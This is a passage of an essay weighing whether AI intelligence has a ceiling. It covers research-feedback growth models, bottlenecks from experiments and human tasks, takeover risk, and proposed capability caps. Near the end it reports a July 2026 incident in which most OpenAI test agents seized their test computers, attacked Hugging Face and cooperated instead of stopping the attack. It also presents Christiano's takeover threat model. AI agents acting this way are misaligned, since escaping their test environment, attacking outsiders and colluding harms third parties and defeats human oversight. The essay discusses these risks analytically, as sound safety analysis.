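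Thorstad also questions how long fast growth could last. A 1960 model fitted past population growth well but predicted an infinite human population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts sustained explosive growth needs extraordinary evidence. He adds that physical limits will slow the process and that a single bottleneck is enough to delay it.

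The physical limits are mostly far away, and a system that improves its software doesn't have to wait for new chips. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. But AI could change the world without an explosion in the mathematical sense. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, if AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger as a case against sustained explosive growth than it would be as a case for a ceiling near human ability.

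Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. For games, however, this depends on the scale, because progress that is linear in Elo points is exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale measures how much better a system has become at AI research. The argument for self-improvement depends on that, and Thorstad is right that its defenders have to supply the evidence.

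### Two processes that level off

A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a computer, and an optimizing compiler tries to make those instructions run fast. Suppose one takes ten minutes to compile its own code, and the new copy does the same job in seven. Compiling the same code again with the new copy produces identical instructions, so the next copy also takes seven minutes. The programmers could have the compiler use the three saved minutes to search more thoroughly for improvements, but the gains would soon shrink.

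The compiler stops improving because it has to preserve what the program does. It can remove wasted steps, but it can't replace its own methods with better ones. An AI researcher could, so the example doesn't show that AI would stop improving too, but it does show that a system can improve itself repeatedly without an explosion.

The other example is a search that makes random attempts and keeps the best. If the attempts are independent and equally good on average, each of the first n is equally likely to be the best so far. The n-th attempt therefore has a 1/n chance of setting a record, and the expected number of records is

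1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

A hundred attempts produce about 5 records, and a million produce about 14. If an AI tried 10,000 times as many ideas as human researchers, it would set only about nine more records.

The value of those records depends on the range of possible results. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 attempts averages 0.99, and a million more attempts would raise that average by less than 0.01. But if the chance of finding an idea worth more than x is 1/x, the best of n ideas is typically worth about 1.4n, so making 100 times as many attempts makes the best idea about 100 times as valuable. Researchers also learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones better than random.

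Yampolskiy cites a related proof by Matt Mahoney about programs that rewrite themselves without any outside information. Anyone who has the first program can recreate the n-th by running the process n times, so the only extra information needed is the number n. For a million rounds, that is about 20 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge. But a short program can be very capable. Given enough time, a program a few pages long could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play. Real AI systems can also run experiments, which bring in new information.

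### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by putting far more people and money into research.

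Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the remaining ideas any easier to find. It could greatly increase the amount of research, though. Economists often describe the balance between the two with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find.

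Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so L = C · A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the first growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, even though every new idea is harder to find than the last.

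When technology grows steadily, λ/β equals the number of times it doubles for each doubling of research effort. Bloom's figures for semiconductors imply about 21 doublings of transistor numbers during roughly four doublings of effort, a ratio of about five. If chips had supplied the research labour in proportion to their number of transistors, chip progress would have accelerated. Chips didn't supply that labour, and new chips also need factories that take years to build, but the figures show that falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

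Estimates for software are much closer to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include values on both sides of 1.

Greater efficiency also doesn't necessarily mean greater intelligence. A system that becomes a thousand times cheaper to run can supply a thousand times as many researchers, but they may all be stuck on the same problems. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

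### When people are the bottleneck

Tadepalli therefore treats AI research as a collection of tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers alone. The substitution parameter σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At zero it can't, so research moves only as fast as its slowest part.

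If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited compute can raise research output to at most L / 0.1², or 100 times what people would produce alone. One factor of ten comes from the people, who can all move to the remaining 10% of the tasks and put ten times as much work into each. The other comes from the unlimited work on the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere.

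| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum output, σ = 0 | Maximum output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

With limited compute, the gain is smaller. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and supplies as much labour as 100 human workforces, output rises about 55-fold, compared with about 93-fold for 1,000 workforces. After that, more computers hardly help, and progress depends on automating the remaining tasks.

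For an explosion to occur in Tadepalli's model, therefore, the cost of running AI must fall fast enough, and AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. He measures each as a return on research, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more computers or people.

His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because each year AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. His estimate for automation, 3.45, comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

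That assumption is doubtful because research tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. Choosing a worthwhile question may take a good researcher only an hour, but it requires judgment, and the agents that tried to reproduce unpublished AI research struggled more with judgment than with long stretches of engineering.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor for a precise figure. He combines estimates of efficiency gains that range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. If he had used only the lowest estimate, the return would have been about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

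The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If a developer has 10,000 chips and each experiment occupies 100 of them for a day, it can run 100 experiments a day, however many AI researchers it has. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments or learn from smaller ones, but nobody knows how much that would help. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. According to Tadepalli, its results range from labour being unable to replace compute to labour replacing it fairly easily.

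### How much AI research does AI do?

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that AI is already speeding up the company's AI development. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one.

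These numbers measure different things, and neither measures how much faster research has become. Writing code is only part of research, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. If AI could do 26% of the tasks without help and none of the others, Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 would limit output to about 1.8 times the human level. The share's rapid rise since February matters more than its current level, because the limit climbs steeply as the share approaches 100%.

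People also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, partly because they define it differently. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any case where better models help produce further improvements, while others reserve it for cases where this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its successor on its own, and says that it hasn't reached that point.

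Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose each unit of progress now leads to 0.1 to 0.2 units of further progress. The total, including the original unit and all later gains, is only 1.11 to 1.25 units, so the feedback adds at most 25%. Naam also argues that progress isn't visibly accelerating and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He concedes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

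A chart in Naam's essay uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight other economists. Two of them are more cautious about what the model can show, and in METR's note on the paper they call its estimates of the feedback "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they ask AI companies to release more data.

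Naam's estimate and Tadepalli's are far apart, but the evidence is too weak to decide between them. The lowest estimate of efficiency gains would put Tadepalli's return about ten times below the threshold, at the pessimistic end of Naam's range. Naam is right that an acceleration should eventually become visible, but we can infer little from its absence so far. In the first example, ability after five years was almost the same with r = ½ as with r = 1, and Claude has led a substantial share of Anthropic's research for only a few months.

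## What a ceiling would mean for AI's power and risks

The power to change the world depends on intelligence, but also on equipment, money, information, time and other people's cooperation. An engineer stranded on an island without tools is as intelligent as before but can build very little. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than people and still make slow progress on some problems. With enough copies and computers, a machine no more intelligent than a good scientist could also become very powerful.

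### When thinking is only part of the work

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the researchers spend eight of them thinking and two on experiments and construction. If they could think infinitely fast, the project would still take two years, so it would finish at most five times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

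1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With f at 0.8, as in the example, thinking ten times faster speeds up the project 3.6-fold, and thinking a hundred times faster speeds it up 4.8-fold, so most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase.

The bound applies to a single project whose steps must happen in sequence. With enough laboratories, a thousand teams of fast thinkers could run a thousand such projects at once and finish them all in two years.

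Economists use the phrase "marginal returns" for what one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. The head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way, and lists five things that can hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
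- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very intelligent agent could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws and habits slow things down. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked technically, but regulation and public fears greatly reduced their use.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

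Amodei's best guess is that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. More generally, he rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

His evidence for the tenfold speed-up is that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often long after they became possible. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

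Better thinkers might well have saved some of those years. But the example relies on hindsight, because a biologist in 1990 had thousands of other curious facts to follow up and could not tell that this one would matter so much.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law treats the time spent on experiments as fixed, but a better thinker may need fewer of them. Genewein and colleagues expect that more capable AI could propose better hypotheses and so waste fewer experiments on bad ones. The effect on the ten-year project could be large:

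| Speed of thinking | Same experiments | Half the experiment time | One tenth of the experiment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 3.6 times | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 times | 9.3 times | 36 times |
| Infinitely fast | 5 times | 10 times | 50 times |

Good thinking can save only a limited number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and a laboratory can test any group of genes to see whether it includes that gene. Testing one gene at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, while testing half of the remaining genes each time takes only ten. But no method can guarantee an answer in nine, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. To do better, a researcher would need prior knowledge that rules out some genes.

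Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. In a standard two-group trial, each group needs roughly 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients per group, while a trial of a stronger drug with a d of 0.5 needs 64. Designing more effective drugs would therefore make trials smaller, but not always shorter.

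The columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) makes a more sceptical argument in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He points out that Los Alamos, where many of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while about 80% went on plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The project needed the physicists, but they could not have built a bomb without the plants.

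Spending is a poor measure of how much intelligence could have helped, though. One of the project's main methods for enriching uranium was to force a gas through porous barriers, which used enormous amounts of electricity. Modern centrifuges need about one fiftieth as much. The project had tried centrifuges and given up on them, so a better design could have shrunk the plants that Mukunda sees as the bottleneck. But engineers needed years of trial and error to make centrifuges reliable, which supports his point about feedback.

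Mukunda thinks intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. Feedback is slower in cancer research, where living tissue can take years to respond to a treatment. He concedes that intelligence may improve researchers' hit rate but says it can't help them avoid this delay. Since people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest, the remaining problems are those where intelligence is worth less, so he expects its power to stop growing.

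Mukunda's other example is the Wright brothers, who beat a better-funded rival, Samuel Langley, to the first powered flight. Langley scaled up models that did not work at full size, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda uses the story to show the value of constant correction, but it also shows that clever people can invent faster ways to get feedback, since testing 200 small wings is far quicker than building 200 aircraft.

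AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, did something similar for biology. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out, often over months or years, and has since predicted more than 200 million. Biologists had to do many slow experiments before the program could replace any. Amodei therefore seems right that intelligence will gradually find ways around its bottlenecks in many fields, but this could take decades in some of them.

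### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps much less with long-term strategy than with work that can be judged as soon as it is finished. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. A chief executive's ten-year strategy depends on thousands of unpredictable people, and nobody knows whether it was good until years later. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

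Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to running a large company, Barak and Edelman would expect executives to score in the top 0.1%.

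The same data support the opposite view too. Executives of the smallest companies scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so the score rises with company size. The difference between a doctor and an executive is also tiny compared with the possible difference between a person and a superintelligence.

Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train AI systems on long tasks. If a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts will get through 100 actions, so the system rarely gets useful feedback. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Reinforcement learning has since worked well in mathematics and programming, but there is still very little evidence about how well it works for strategies that take years.

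One reader objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. An AI chief executive could also revise its plan every hour as news came in, so it wouldn't need to predict the whole course of events in advance. Barak and Edelman make a good case against elaborate plans that depend on exact predictions ten years ahead, but a less convincing one against an AI system that makes better decisions than its rivals every day.

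### Nobody can say whether AI could cure ageing

Genewein and colleagues explain why it is so hard to turn the known limits into a list of things that AI will never do. For example, a superintelligence couldn't search every possible chess game to find provably perfect moves, but it wouldn't need to, because approximate methods already work so well.

To show that a practical feat is infeasible, someone would have to prove that even good approximate solutions take too much computation to find, and theorists have few results of this kind. For many problems, researchers can only learn how good an approximation they can get with little computation by searching for one.

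None of the known limits settles whether AI could cure ageing. No known physical law requires people to die at around 80. Amodei notes that some turtles live for 200 years and that existing drugs can lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25% to 50%. He thinks AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150.

The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that any treatment could make a human do so. Amodei also says a doubling would be "on trend", since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. This is weak evidence, because that increase came mostly from fewer deaths in childhood, as he acknowledges, and slowing ageing is a different problem. Slowing ageing is also hard to study, because a direct test takes decades. Amodei thinks researchers most need reliable measurements that show early whether a treatment works.

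### How high the ceiling is

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks the ceiling on intelligence itself may be fairly near. In posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. He doesn't think individual people have quite reached the optimum, and he expects machines to have other advantages.

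Even if he is right, science could speed up enormously. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the same AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They also mention a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold each year, which would turn 10,000 AI researchers into more than six million in two years. None of them would be more brilliant than the best people, so they would help less with problems that need ideas no human could have.

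Such a workforce could also concentrate power. A government or company now needs thousands of people to carry out its plans, and some of them may refuse. Whoever controlled enough chips could do without many of those people.

With a ceiling moderately above human ability, AI might outperform the best scientists as the best chess programs outperform grandmasters. A leading company would have a real advantage over its rivals but might not keep it. Suppose the leader's system doubles in ability each year, and a rival makes the same progress one year later. Without a ceiling, the leader would always be twice as capable as the rival. But if the ceiling is eight times the leader's present ability, the leader reaches it after three years and the rival catches up a year later.

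A temporary lead can still do permanent damage, for example if the leader uses it to break into its rivals' computers. Equal ability doesn't mean equal power, because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an AI.

If the ceiling is far above human ability, a single system might eventually outperform whole research fields. Mathematics and software would probably advance the most, since thinking takes up most of the time there, while experiments would still slow medical research. People would also find it much harder to check what such a system was doing. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than people. No accepted scale gives that number a meaning, but a high ceiling leaves room for systems whose plans no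 human could follow.

### Why a low ceiling would not make AI safe

A ceiling makes people safer only if the dangerous abilities lie above it, and some clearly don't. People invented nuclear weapons with human intelligence. Smallpox, which has no intelligence, killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that AI begins to raise concerns for civilisation at the level he had earlier called "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. Each copy would be only slightly smarter than the best humans. Most of the model's advantage over a human expert would come from speed and numbers, which a ceiling on intelligence doesn't limit.

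Paul Christiano made a similar argument in three lectures in November 2026, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. If people built such AI as quickly and easily as they could, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even, which is a personal judgment rather than a calculation. His case rests on hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons, none of which obviously requires intelligence far beyond the human level.

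He also points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, although the agents didn't try to seize full control or treat people as obstacles. The agents worked together, so the incident can be explained without a single superhuman mind.

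A low ceiling would still weaken the classic argument about an intelligence explosion, in which one system improves itself so quickly that it soon outclasses everyone else combined. If every system stops near the human level, rivals can reach the same level, so no system could get that far ahead through intelligence alone. Defenders could then use AI about as capable as any attacker's, and people would have a better chance of understanding what a system had done.

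Barak and Edelman similarly argue that anyone asking whether AI could take over should compare it with future people who have powerful AI tools of their own, not with people as they are now. For example, defenders could use such tools to write software that is provably secure against certain attacks. Barak and Edelman expect plenty of conflict in such a world, but no single system that dominates all the others.

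This reassurance depends on the defenders' AI being trustworthy. The Hugging Face agents were about equally capable, and many of them cooperated with each other instead of stopping the attack. Attackers may also have the easier job, since they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to fix them all.

### Should developers impose a ceiling?

If no natural ceiling keeps AI at a safe level, people could try to impose a cap. Unlike a natural ceiling, a cap works only if developers obey it.

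The idea of limiting how intelligent future AI systems may become gained support quickly in the autumn of 2026. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, the journalist Casey Newton (2026) reported that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley in early October, wanted such a limit. The conference rules prevented him from naming the speakers, who gave few details. He listed possible forms of a limit, such as restricting the use of leading models for AI research, limiting how much compute a system can use or how many copies of itself it can run, and stopping companies from releasing models above a certain level.

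Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed the limits on 22 November, with perplexity as the common measure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the proposal eight days later. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to prove that their safeguards are good enough before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

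Altman and Brockman mainly argue that even a system designed to do what people want could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They also say that common rules would let companies be careful without falling behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to pause too, but any company that slows down alone faces the same disadvantage.

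Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that the proposed limit would be relative to people and could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. This leaves open which people AI should be compared with. If people with AI assistants count as more capable, then each improvement in AI could raise the limit on AI.

Amodei has called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari goes further and wants Congress to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

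Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a yardstick. It is e raised to the power of a language model's loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. By the corrected scaling formula, Chinchilla, a model from 2022, had a perplexity of about 7.2, only about one point higher than the roughly 6.2 that a perfect predictor of the same text would have.

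A developer could also stay below a perplexity threshold and make the model more capable through reinforcement learning or by giving it more time to think, since neither has to improve its prediction of ordinary text. One advantage of perplexity is that developers can estimate it from scaling laws before they train a model. OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests, which would help, but none of them would limit the number of copies of a model.

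Newton's main objection to a cap is that nobody can enforce it. No company or country can impose one on the rest of the world, and the US government opposes such restrictions. Genewein and colleagues add that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that military and economic competition favours states that adopt powerful technology. In their account, supporters of slowing down say it would give societies time to adapt, while critics say it would delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity.

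How much a cap would slow medical progress depends on where it is. Amodei's forecast that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more assumes only the level of AI he calls "powerful AI". A cap well above that level might delay medicine only a little, particularly where experiments are the bottleneck. But Amodei thinks the danger to civilisation begins at that level, so a cap low enough to prevent it would also prevent many of the medical benefits. A higher cap could still stop developers from building systems that no human can understand, but it would do little about millions of fast copies of a system that people can understand.
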